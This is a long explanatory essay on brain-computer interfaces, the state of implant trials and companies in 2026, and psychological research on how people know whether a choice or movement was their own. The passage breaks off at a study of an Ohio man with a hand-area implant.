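# Merging with AI through brain-computer interfaces, and whether people can still tell which choices are their own

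## What would it mean for humans and AI to merge, and how far has it gone?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or speech. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain using electricity, magnetism or ultrasound. The computer scientist Jacques Vidal introduced the term in 1973, and for most of the time since, researchers have built BCIs for people who cannot move or speak because of paralysis. In the past few years, developers have connected these devices to AI models that guess, complete and sometimes act on what the user intends. Meanwhile, ordinary AI systems now advise people and write for them without an implant.

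Merging with AI is the idea that this connection could become so close that person and machine work as a unit. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and co-founded the start-up Merge Labs, have both promoted it as a way for humans to keep up with AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the start-up's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". That leaves open when a merger would have happened, and there is no obvious line between using a machine and having merged with it. It is easier to treat merger as a matter of degree, with four steps:

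1. A commanded tool. The person gives an explicit instruction and the machine carries it out, as when someone asks a chatbot to translate a letter.
2. A suggesting assistant. The machine puts forward options, such as a drafted reply, and the person accepts, edits or ignores them.
3. An intent-reading interface. The machine records brain activity and estimates from it what the person means to do.
4. A brain-changing interface. The machine also stimulates the brain, so that influence runs in both directions.

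The person's opportunity to refuse changes from step to step. Someone who types a command or reads a suggestion has a moment to reconsider. An intent-reading interface can act on a guess about what the person intends before the person has made that intention explicit. With a brain-changing interface, the machine may be one of the causes of the intention.

The steps do not measure how much a machine influences its user. A man who closes a robotic glove by imagining a grasp is using an intent-reading interface, but nobody would think the glove changes what he wants to do. A chatbot that drafts all of someone's letters needs no electrodes and may well have a larger effect on what that person says. Several current devices also combine more than one step.

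### From electrode to action

*Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, describes a BCI as a loop that acquires a signal, processes it, produces an output and gives the user feedback. In a simple system, electrodes on the scalp acquire the signal.

The electrodes pick up small voltages, and software removes as much of the noise from blinks and muscles as it can. It then extracts a feature, a measurable property of the signal that the user can reliably change. One common feature is the mu rhythm, a wave of 8 to 12 cycles per second over the part of the brain that handles movement and touch. The rhythm is strong at rest and weakens on the opposite side of the brain about two seconds before a person moves a hand. It also weakens when the person only imagines the movement, so someone with complete paralysis can still use such a system.

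A program called the decoder then maps the recorded brain signals to an estimate of what the person intends. It may simply check whether the feature has crossed a threshold, or it may be a machine-learning model trained on recordings of the same user imagining movements on cue. A final program translates the estimate into a command, such as "move the cursor up". The user sees the cursor move and adjusts. Wolpaw and colleagues built a cursor of roughly this kind in 1991.

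The decoder's output is always an estimate, and usually only the user can tell whether it was right. Some systems also check for errors automatically. The brain produces a distinctive electrical signal within half a second of an incorrect action, which the decoder can use to improve its accuracy.

BCIs also differ in how much the user does on purpose. *Consent in flux* (2026), a paper on informed consent, separates active BCIs, in which the user performs a mental task such as imagining a movement, from reactive ones, which depend on the user's attention to something outside. In a typical reactive speller, letters flash on a screen, and the brain responds about 300 milliseconds after the letter the user is waiting for flashes. Passive BCIs measure ongoing brain activity without the user performing any task. If a passive system acted on its readings, it would do so without a command from the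 user, so it would be hard to say whose choice the action was.

A BCI that only reads the brain can also change it, because feedback trains the user as well as the machine. Stroke therapists use this effect by pairing imagined movements with real ones that a robot or muscle stimulation produces. Kruse and colleagues, in a meta-analysis cited by Jain and colleagues, pooled 329 stroke patients from 11 studies and found that training with a scalp BCI improved arm function more than the control treatments did. The standardised difference was 0.39, a small to moderate effect. These changes come through practice, which the patient takes part in and knows about, whereas brain stimulation can work without the patient's participation or knowledge.

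### Better signals, more surgery

Electrodes that penetrate the cortex give the richest signal because they can pick up the firing of single neurons. In general, recordings from inside the skull have a signal-to-noise ratio about 100 times that of scalp recordings. Implanting the electrodes requires an operation through the skull, with some risk of bleeding, infection and seizures. The signal also drifts, and *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (2025) notes that decoders relying on single-neuron firing typically need frequent recalibration.

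The best safety record for penetrating electrodes comes from BrainGate, a long-running American trial. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reports that BrainGate's 14 participants had 68 device-related adverse events over 12,203 days of follow-up, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were skin irritation or similar trouble around the incision or the connector that passed through the scalp, and no device-related infection inside the skull required treatment in hospital. That is fairly reassuring for one device, but it gives little idea of what a different implant would do over twenty years.

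Other arrays lie on the surface of the brain or just above its outer membrane. Each contact averages the activity of about 500,000 neurons, according to Jain and colleagues, so fine detail is lost. No electrode pierces the tissue, but surgeons must still open the skull. One woman in Utrecht used a surface implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control eventually became unreliable, although her doctors found no technical fault. Xing and colleagues count this kind of dependence as a safety matter.

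A third route goes through a blood vessel. Synchron makes the Stentrode, a mesh tube carrying electrodes. A doctor threads it up from the jugular vein in the neck until it rests beside the motor cortex, the region that sends commands to the muscles. This avoids opening the skull, but it puts a permanent object in a vein, and the four patients in the first trial took anti-clotting drugs for a year. After 12 months, none had a blocked vessel, and the eight adverse effects from the device were all mild.

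The signal has to cross the vessel wall, and the veins limit where the electrodes can go. *Applications of Endovascular Brain–Computer Interface in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), a review favourable to the method, ranks the method's resolution above that of arrays outside the brain's outer membrane and slightly below that of arrays underneath it. *Motor Cortex Coverage Predicts Signal Strength of a Stentrode Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface* (2025), an analysis of 10 recipients, found that signal strength depended on how much of the motor cortex the device covered.

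Scalp recording, or electroencephalography (EEG), carries no surgical risk and costs little. It picks up changes in brain activity quickly but locates them only to within a few centimetres, and eye and body movements contaminate the signal. It is much better for distinguishing an alert person from a tired one than for distinguishing one intended word from another.

Functional ultrasound imaging is the newest candidate. It measures blood flow, which rises where neurons are active, and it reaches deeper than surface electrodes. But blood responds slowly. In functional MRI, which also relies on changes in the blood, the response peaks three to six seconds after the neurons begin to fire, and any such method has some lag. Ultrasound through an intact skull would avoid the risks of surgery, but no such device has a long record of daily use.

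### The position in December 2026

Very few people have an implanted BCI, though counts vary. A review cited by Xing and colleagues found 67 participants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025) identified 80. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) put the figure at roughly 90 in November 2025. In October 2026, Will Biederman, an engineer who designed a chip for Neuralink's first implants, wrote of "only around one hundred people" (quoted in Constantin, *'The pieces are finally in place'*, 2026).

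Biederman's figure looks a little low. Neuralink had at least 13 recipients in November 2025 and more than 30 a year later, and a Chinese trial had 32 participants, some of whom the earlier counts may have missed. Adding these to the 90 gives roughly 110 to 140, and the order of magnitude is not in doubt. Everything known about living with an implanted BCI comes from this group.

Neuralink's device sits in the skull, and a robot inserts its flexible electrode threads into the brain. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026), stresses that the FDA has allowed a trial but has not approved the implant. People with ALS, a disease that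 destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Neuralink did not say how many people will take part or for how long. Its *Clinical Trials* page also lists active studies of device control and of speech, and a planned one of artificial vision.

Synchron had seemed to be ahead in June 2026, when Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) described it as preparing its own pivotal trial within the year. In November it paused enrollment in the trial of its second-generation device. 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), a Chinese article relaying WIRED's reporting, traces the pause to the lead, the wire that joins the electrodes to the electronics elsewhere in the body. Synchron says that it made the decision itself and has found no safety problem. The company has raised $345 million but has only 10 recipients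 of its first-generation device, a contrast typical of the field. One of them has used the device for more than five years.

China was the first country to let a company sell an implanted BCI. Its regulator approved NEO, made by Neuracle Technology, on 13 March 2026, and surgeons in Shanghai implanted the first commercial unit on 13 July (Liu, 2026, *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*). NEO has eight electrodes above the brain's outer membrane and drives a robotic glove for people with spinal injuries in the neck. A Taiwanese news report, *中國腦機介面率先商用獲准 領先馬斯克 Neuralink* (康, 2026), gives a 100% success rate in controlling grasps for the 32 trial participants, but this figure is hard to interpret without details of the task.

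A second Chinese company, NeuroXess, has an implant for hand movement that entered fast-track review in July (Qi, 2026, *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*). Chinese BCI companies raised 9.37 billion yuan between 2013 and May 2026, but Liu describes most of them as still in research, clinical trials or early medical use.

The companies that talk most about merging have achieved the least so far. Merge Labs raised about $250 million in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) quotes its plan to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without putting implants in brain tissue. Biederman's own start-up, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million for an ultrasound wearable and in October was enrolling volunteers for its first human study. EEG headsets are already on sale, and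 many thousands of people use them to score their focus or tiredness.

| Product | Step reached | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and writing assistants | Commanded tool and suggesting assistant | In general use |
| Neuralink | Intent-reading interface; a chatbot also drafts replies for one participant | More than 30 recipients; pivotal trial allowed |
| Synchron Stentrode | Intent-reading interface with AI-suggested replies | 10 first-generation recipients; enrolment on hold |
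| NEO | Intent-reading interface | On sale in China; 32 trial participants |
| NeuroXess | Intent-reading interface | In fast-track review |
| Paradromics Connexus | Intent-reading interface | Early feasibility study |
| CorTec Brain Interchange | Brain-changing interface | Both functions shown in one patient |
| Consumer EEG headsets | Short of an intent-reading interface: they estimate states such as alertness | On sale |
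| Merge Labs, Bridge Neurotech | None yet | In development |

Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used its implant to speak in real time in words she chose herself, including on a phone call with her grandchildren. CorTec's implant stimulated a patient's brain to help him recover movement after a stroke, and he also used it to control a computer. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive said he knew of no earlier case of one implant doing both.

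University researchers have gone further with stimulation than the companies have. Xing and colleagues describe five participants who received more than 170 million pulses over 2 to 10 years in research on restoring touch. The pulses were meant to produce feelings of touch, not to influence what the participants wanted. On 53 occasions a sensation outlasted the pulses, usually by less than ten seconds, and none of these sensations was painful.

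### What the implants read, and three words to keep apart

Most implants now in trials record from the motor cortex and decode attempted or imagined movement. A Stentrode user picks an option on a screen by imagining a foot movement. The decoder detects the imagined movement but not the user's reason for picking that option, so it is premature to describe these devices as mind-reading. Maryam Shanechi, who builds models of brain activity at the University of Southern California, told Scientific American that what a BCI can decode is limited by its training data, which are hard to get.

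There are exceptions. Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology has placed electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning and attention, and used them to decode a handful of internally spoken words in two participants. In a participant playing blackjack, the group found neurons that became active when the player decided whether to take another card. In unpublished work, Synchron says it can detect from the motor cortex that a user is about to select the wrong option, slightly before the user notices.

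Nancy Smith, one of Andersen's participants, had been paralysed from the neck down in a car crash. She had played the piano before the crash, and her implant let her play simple tunes by imagining her fingers on an on-screen keyboard. The system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to press a key. To Smith, the piano seemed to be playing by itself, as if it "knew the tune".

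Smith had agency, the capacity to act on one's own intentions, because she meant to play the tune and the notes followed from that intention. But she lacked the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action, which can be present or absent whatever the true cause. A person can also feel that they caused an action when they did not. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, wonders whether users who hand some control to an AI will find the result alien or will "just begin to feel" that it was what they had wanted all along.

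Autonomy is broader than agency or the sense of agency. It means governing one's life by motives and reasons that are one's own. Suppose a man answers all his messages by choosing among replies that a chatbot drafts. He chooses on purpose and feels that he is choosing, so neither his agency nor his sense of agency is in question. But if after a year he holds opinions that he picked up from the drafts and never examined, his autonomy may be in question. Recording his brain activity or asking him whether each choice felt like his would not settle whether his opinions are his own. Smith's case is closer to the reverse. The keys seemed to her to move by themselves, but she had wanted to make music again long before a machine could help her do it.

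## How does a person know that an action or choice was their own?

Nancy Smith knew that she was playing the tune, but she did not feel that she was doing it. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes two layers of the sense of agency, and a person can have one without the other, as Smith did. The feeling of agency is a faint background sense of control that people rarely attend to. The judgement of agency is the conclusion they reach, using whatever they know about the situation, when they ask themselves who did something. Someone alone in a room who presses a switch and hears an unexpected bang may not feel that they caused it, but will probably work out that they did.

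Both layers can be wrong. Most of the buttons at New York's pedestrian crossings do nothing because timers control the lights, according to a survey that Moore cites, but few of the people who press them notice.

### The comparator model

The most influential account of the feeling of agency comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup. According to the comparator model, the following happens:

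1. She forms a goal, which is to have her hand on the cup.
2. Her motor system sends a command to the muscles.
3. A copy of that command, called the efference copy, stays in the brain. Her motor system uses it to predict where the arm will go and what she will see and feel on the way.
4. The arm moves, and her eyes, skin and joints send back information about what actually happened.
5. Her brain compares the prediction with this feedback. If the mismatch is small, she feels that she moved her arm. If it is large, the movement feels like something that happened to her.

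The motor system also compares the prediction with the goal, so it can adjust a bad reach before the arm has gone far wrong. If it waited for feedback, which is slow, it would correct its errors late. On this view, the feeling of agency is a by-product of the processes that make movement accurate.

The model explains why people cannot tickle themselves. A touch that the brain has predicted feels weaker than one it has not. Blakemore and colleagues used a machine to delay the touch produced by a person's tickling movement. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* recounts that, with the delay, participants experienced the touch as if someone else had produced it. Smith's piano may be similar, because the notes came earlier than she would have predicted.

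The evidence for the model is stronger for touch and movement than for events on a screen. If the brain dampens whatever it predicts, the effect should also appear in vision, and an experiment published in 2010 seemed to show that it did. Schwarz and colleagues (2018) then ran three large experiments on sights that people had learned to expect from their own actions, and found no dampening. FORRT's replication database lists this as a failed replication in its entry *A New Look at Sensory Attenuation*.

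People can also be unsure whether a movement is their own even when what they see matches what they did. In one experiment that Moore describes, people tapped a gloved finger while watching a slightly delayed video of a gloved hand. The hand was always their own, but the experimenters had told them that it might sometimes be someone else's. Their impression alternated between "me" and "the other person", although the set-up stayed the same.

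The comparison contains no separate information about what produced the result, so if a machine delivers what a person predicted, at about the time they predicted it, the person should feel that they did it. In a study reviewed in *Whose mind is it anyway?* (Villa, Barth and colleagues, 2025), Kasahara and colleagues tested something close to this by using electrical stimulation to make people's fingers tap a target. When the stimulation came 160 milliseconds after the target appeared, participants tapped faster than they could have by themselves. They reported more agency than with conventional stimulation, but they reported the most agency for taps that were fully their own. Coyle and colleagues tested a computer mouse that pulled the cursor towards its target. Mild assistance did not measurably reduce the sense of agency, but medium and strong assistance did.

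### Measuring agency with a clock

Researchers can measure the sense of agency by asking people how much control they felt, but the experience is faint, and participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Many researchers therefore measure intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras introduced the method in 2002. A participant watches a fast clock hand and presses a key whenever they like, and a tone sounds 250 milliseconds later. On some trials the participant reports where the hand was at the key press, and on others where it was at the tone. Separate trials with only a key press or only a tone give a baseline, because people misjudge single events too. Compared with that baseline, participants placed the key press about 15 milliseconds too late and the tone about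 46 milliseconds too early, so they perceived the gap as 61 milliseconds shorter, or roughly a quarter. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart than at baseline. Other researchers ask people to estimate the interval directly, without a clock.

The main objection is that binding may track causation rather than agency. People who believe that one event caused another may perceive the two as closer together in time, even if no one acted intentionally. In the original experiment, the key press was both voluntary and the apparent cause of the tone, so the result could reflect either. Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2019 that the perceived interval shrank in the same way without any intentional action. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that this study had missed a real difference, because people who judge a mixture of short and long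 intervals tend to drift towards the average. Wiesing and Zimmermann presented each interval length in its own block of trials and found more shrinkage when participants acted than when they did not.

Intention therefore seems to contribute to binding, but Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, also lists predictability and attention as possible causes. Kong notes that binding often does not correlate with people's reports of their own control, so a binding score alone does not prove that someone felt in control.

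### Weighing one cue against another

Moore and his colleagues proposed that the brain uses several sources of evidence about agency and relies most on whichever is most reliable at the time, a process they call cue integration. An experiment on binding supports this. When a tone usually followed a key press, participants' perception of the press shifted towards the tone even on trials without a tone, so prediction alone was enough to cause the shift. When the tone was harder to predict, the shift appeared only if the tone sounded. People with schizophrenia, whose motor predictions are unreliable, also rely more than other people on what they see when judging whether a movement was theirs.

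Moore states the idea in words, and a formula for it comes from research on perception, such as studies of how people combine sight and touch. Each cue gets a weight proportional to 1/variance, where the variance measures how much the cue's readings scatter. The weights add up to one, and the estimate is the weighted average of the readings.

Suppose a man moves a cursor to a target with help from software that he does not know about, and he contributes 20% of the movement (an invented figure). His brain has two cues to how much he contributed.

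| Cue | Estimate of his share | Standard deviation | Variance | 1/variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensations from his own hand | 20% | 30 | 900 | 0.0011 | 0.1 |
| The cursor going where he wanted | 90% | 10 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.9 |

The combined estimate is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 90 = 83%, so he feels that he did most of the work, although the cue of 20% from his hand was correct. The variance of the combined estimate is 1 ÷ (0.0011 + 0.0100), or about 90, which is lower than that of either cue. He is therefore wrong, and a little more certain than he would have been with the screen alone. If the signal from his hand had been as precise as the one from the screen, the weights would have been equal and the estimate would have been 55%.

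The misleading cue outweighs the others because reliability here means consistency, and the formula has no term for whether a consistent cue is wrong. Software that always delivers what the user wanted provides a highly consistent cue. A paralysed BCI user who gets no sensations from a moving limb would have to depend on the screen even more.

Nobody has established that the sense of agency follows this formula closely. The formula assumes that the errors in the two cues are independent, which may not be true when both cues come from the same action. Moore himself says the theory needs more thorough testing. The general idea that people rely on outside evidence when their internal evidence is poor has better support than any particular set of weights.

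### A thought just before the act

Daniel Wegner, a psychologist then at the University of Virginia, went further, arguing that the feeling of having willed an action is always an inference. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it does. You think it again, and it moves again. You would soon start to feel that you were moving the branch. In their view, much the same happens when people move their own arms and legs. They have a thought about what is going to happen, see it happen, and conclude that the thought caused it.

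People infer that a thought caused their action only when the thought comes shortly before the action (priority), the thought fits the action (consistency), and the action has no other obvious cause (exclusivity). For example, someone who imagines a branch moving just before it moves may feel that they moved it, but not if they see a lumberjack shaking the tree. Even when all three conditions are met, unconscious processes may have produced both the thought and the action, and the person would have no way of telling.

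Wegner and Wheatley tested priority in an experiment known as "I Spy". Each of 51 students sat opposite a second participant who secretly worked for the experimenters. Both put their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 toys. About every 30 seconds, the student heard music through headphones as a cue to stop the cursor. The student then rated the stop on a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", which the researchers converted to 0–100.

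The student also heard single words, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials the accomplice, following instructions through her own headphones, steered the cursor to a particular object, such as the swan. The student heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students rated their intention to make the stop higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before it than when the word came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. They apparently felt they had intended a stop that the accomplice had forced, because they had been thinking of the object just before it happened.

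The result is famous but not especially strong. The effect only just reached statistical significance. The accomplice often failed to force the stop, which left between 27 and 40 usable ratings at each time point, and only eight students had usable ratings at all four time points. The students gave forced stops an average rating of 52 and stops they were free to make just 56, so they seem to have been unsure about their own part throughout. Wegner and Wheatley did check whether hearing a word drew the students towards the object when the accomplice was not steering, and it did not. Philosophers have also objected that the students really were moving the board with their hands, so they may have felt that they were contributing to a joint action. That would not be an illusion of having caused something they did not do.

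Later researchers have mostly tested the theory with new tasks rather than repeating I Spy, with mixed results. In *Everyday magical powers* (2006), people who had been led to think ill of someone were more likely to believe they had harmed that person with a voodoo hex. Spectators who had pictured a basketball player succeeding were more likely to think they had influenced his shots. In *The Eureka Error*, Preston and Wegner found a similar mistake about thinking. Pairs took turns solving anagrams, and participants more often claimed their partner's answers as their own if they had been squeezing a handgrip while working and the effort eased as the solution appeared.

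Other results have not held up. Linser and Goschke reported in 2007 that hints flashed too briefly to notice could make people feel more in control of events they did not control. Researchers who later tried something similar found an effect only when participants consciously saw the hints, and a second experiment found no effect on judgements of control. There is better evidence that conscious thoughts affect people's sense of control than that unconscious ones do.

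People also make the opposite error and attribute their own actions to someone else. Wegner and Fuller asked students to rest their fingers beneath a partner's and answer simple yes-or-no questions on the partner's behalf by sensing the partner's tiny muscle movements. The partner was another accomplice and heard no questions, so the students must have produced the answers themselves. They answered 87% correctly but gave the partner 37% of the credit. The same thing happened in facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper steadies a disabled person's hand at a keyboard. Helpers sincerely believed that the other person was writing, but all of the content came from the helpers.

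Inference probably doesn't fully explain how people know an action was their own. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a review of ageing and agency, notes that Wegner's theory has trouble explaining why small errors in movement change the feeling of control, which the comparator model explains well. But if the theory is even partly right, an influence is most likely to feel like one's own will when it is hidden. A suggestion that brings an idea to mind just before someone acts on it meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if the person doesn't notice where the idea came from. Suggestions from AI writing assistants could easily meet all three.

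### What happens in the brain before a decision?

Wegner and Wheatley drew support from the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who had used the same kind of clock in the 1980s. Libet asked people to move a finger whenever they felt like it and to report where the clock hand was when they first became aware of intending to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movement. The build-up began at least 550 milliseconds before the finger moved, but people reported becoming aware of the intention only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Many readers concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of the decision.

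Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene offered a different reading in 2012. They supposed that activity in the motor system wanders up and down at random, and that a movement starts when it happens to cross a threshold. In each small step of time Δt, the activity x changes by

(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, steady push from the instruction to move at some point, kx is a leak that pulls the activity back down, and the last term is random noise of size c. The push is too weak to bring the activity to the threshold on its own, so the noise determines when the movement happens.

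Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging backwards. If Schurger and colleagues are right, this procedure selects stretches in which the noise was drifting upwards. The average shows a smooth rise that looks like preparation, even though no decision had been made when it began. The decision would come when the activity crosses the threshold, which is much closer to the time people report. The model also implies that someone told to move at an unexpected moment should respond faster if the activity is already high. Schurger and colleagues interrupted people with clicks and found roughly that pattern.

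In this continuing debate, Kong notes that similar build-ups appear before decisions that involve no movement, and before movements that people prepare and then withhold. A BCI that acted on the early build-up could therefore carry out movements that the user would never have made.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

All of these experiments concern small movements. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, then at Lund University in Sweden, and their colleagues tested whether people can recognise their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. On three of these trials, he used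 a conjuring trick, with a second card hidden behind the first, to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of cases. The figure rose to no more than 26% when the researchers included everyone who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Participants with unlimited time to look at the faces noticed slightly more swaps but still missed most of them. The similarity of the two faces made no clear difference. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice choice blindness.

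People who missed the swap went on to explain a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked was not wearing any. Others mentioned features of the face they had originally preferred, which may have been their real reasons for choosing it. The researchers found little difference in detail, emotion or confidence between these explanations and those people gave for their real choices. Afterwards, the researchers described an experiment of this sort to the participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them said they would have spotted the swap.

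Choosing between strangers' faces matters little to most people, and some participants may have been too polite to object, but the effect also appears with opinions. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral issues and secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. The group has also found that people who accept a swapped face are more likely to choose it when they see the same pair again, so a false belief about a past choice can change a later one.

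Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had made the general argument in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they cited qualities such as the knit. None mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it had mattered, nearly all denied that it could have.

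Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices. When people explain a choice, they use general theories about why anyone would make it. Their explanations are often right because the theories are, but an outside observer with the same theories could have done about as well. A confident and plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the stated reasons produced the choice. The argument does not imply that people are ignorant of what they want or of what they were thinking about.

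### The feeling of moving and the feeling of deciding

Very little research connects these two lines of work. Most experiments on the sense of agency measure whether people feel that they moved something or caused a tone, and the standard definition encourages this. Cornelio, Haggard and colleagues (2022), in *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration*, define the sense of agency as an experience tied to actual movements made to reach a goal. By that definition, a man who lets a chatbot decide for him and then types the answer himself has lost no sense of agency.

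Villa and colleagues looked for studies that measured or considered the sense of agency in people using technology meant to improve their thinking. They screened 434 publications on human–computer interaction from 2003 to 2023 and found none. When they widened the search to related fields, such as virtual reality and assisted movement, they found 27. Most of those that measured agency relied on questionnaires, often with a single question.

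Villa and colleagues then tried to fill the gap with brain recordings. They used an existing dataset from 27 people who had played a card game that involved taking risks. In one condition, the experimenters told participants that an AI system was reading their brain activity and playing inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking. No such system existed, but only one participant flatly disbelieved in it. EEG power in the alpha and low beta frequency bands was slightly higher when people thought they had help. Villa and colleagues interpret this as a reduced sense of agency.

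That interpretation is hard to accept. Nobody asked the participants how much agency they felt, so the EEG can't be checked against their own reports. Both frequency bands also vary with attention and mental effort. An earlier study that Villa and colleagues cite had linked higher power in these bands to a stronger sense of agency, which would reverse the conclusion. The recordings suggest that believing in AI help changes brain activity, but they don't show whether people felt less responsible for their decisions.

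Kong proposes to directly measure the missing part, decision-level agency, which she defines as the experience of forming an intention and committing to it. She distinguishes it from the experience of causing an outcome and the experience of controlling a movement. A person can have decision-level agency without moving, for instance when they decide not to reply to a message. Some evidence suggests that people can feel agency over purely mental acts. Lopez-Sola and colleagues led participants to believe that either a movement or a particular thought was triggering a sound, and participants reported about the same amount of agency in both cases.

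Kong offers five predictions with her framework, as proposals for future experiments. One is that suggestions from an AI will lower people's ratings of how much they made the decision themselves, without changing their sense of controlling the outcome. To test this, she proposes having people rate choices they generated themselves and choices that an "AI agent" strongly suggested.

The prediction is plausible when people know that the suggestion came from an AI, because they are then aware of another possible cause of their choice. It is much less plausible when the influence is hidden. Johansson and Hall's participants defended choices they had never made, and presumably would also have given those choices high ratings for decision-level agency. To detect hidden influence, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to receive the AI's suggestions or not, measure how much the suggestions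 changed their choices, and check whether the ratings changed too.

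## Do people feel that what a brain implant does is their own doing?

A BCI puts a computer between the intention to move and the movement, so an experimenter can intervene between them much more easily than with an ordinary arm. The experimenter can delay the result, reverse it or produce it without any command, and then ask whether the user felt in control. Researchers have done this with healthy volunteers wearing EEG caps and with one man who had an implant.

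### Cursors and robotic hands

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor by imagining clasping their left or right hand. An arrow showed them which way to move it. After each attempt, they answered yes or no to whether they had felt as if they were controlling the cursor.

For eight of the participants, the computer delayed the decoder's output by up to 3.75 seconds. On half of their main trials, it also reversed the direction, so that imagining a left-hand movement sent the cursor right. When the direction was correct, they reported control on 84% of trials without an added delay and on 58% with the longest one. When the direction was reversed, they reported control on 20% to 34% of trials, whatever the delay. The other seven participants tried shorter delays, and those of a second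 or less made no measurable difference. With ordinary movements, a delay of only 150 to 300 milliseconds can weaken the feeling of control. EEG users may tolerate longer delays because their cursor is always slow and somewhat unreliable.

On some trials the cursor moved at random, regardless of brain activity. Participants still reported control on 39% of these trials on average, although individuals varied widely. Their answers depended on where the cursor went. When it happened to move in the right direction for about 65% of a trial, they were as likely to report control as not. In the main trials, once Evans and colleagues had accounted for the cursor's path, how well participants had produced the required brain signal explained almost none of the remaining variation in their answers.

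The same was true when the interference happened to help. The decoder was right only about 77% of the time in the first group, and on some reversed trials a participant's signal was so poor that the decoder misread it and the reversal sent the cursor the right way. Participants then tended to feel in control, although the cursor was doing the opposite of what the decoder had read. These corrections were accidental, since the experiment included no software meant to help participants, but they suggest that people will accept a correction as their own doing if it produces the result they wanted.

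*How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, each with 30 healthy people. Participants imagined a hand movement to make a robotic hand press a key. They rated each press from 0 (the hand had moved on its own) to 10 (it had moved according to their will). Those with more accurate decoders gave higher ratings, although nobody had told them how accurate their decoders were.

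Caspar and colleagues take this as a sign that the sense of agency over a BCI may not be an illusion. But we would also expect this finding if Evans and colleagues are right. A better decoder makes the hand move when the user wants it to, so participants could have based their ratings entirely on what they saw.

Participants also estimated the time between the key press and the tone. This was a measure of intentional binding, in which the gap between an action and its result seems shorter when the person intended the action. In the first study, which had usable data from 27 participants, the average estimate was about the same whether they pressed the key themselves or used the robotic hand. Neither study included unintended presses for comparison, so we can't tell whether the robotic hand produced any binding, and the similar estimates don't establish that people feel as much agency without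 moving their bodies.

The average also hides a reversal between the shortest and longest delays. At the shortest delay, participants estimated 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one. At the longest, they estimated 624 and 541. Estimates for the robotic hand were closer to the middle of the range, which often happens when people are unsure. Participants were also more tired when they used the robotic hand, because it always came second. In the second study, participants did seem to estimate shorter intervals for presses that felt more controlled, as binding would predict, but the correlation was only −0.11. Control was poor in any case, because the decoders were only about 60% accurate and guessing would have given 50%.

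### One man and his own hand

The best evidence from an implant comes from a man in Ohio who could not move his hands after a spinal cord injury in his neck. Surgeons had placed 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. A decoder identified the movement he was attempting, and a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to produce it. The researchers could also make his own hand move differently from how he was trying to move it.

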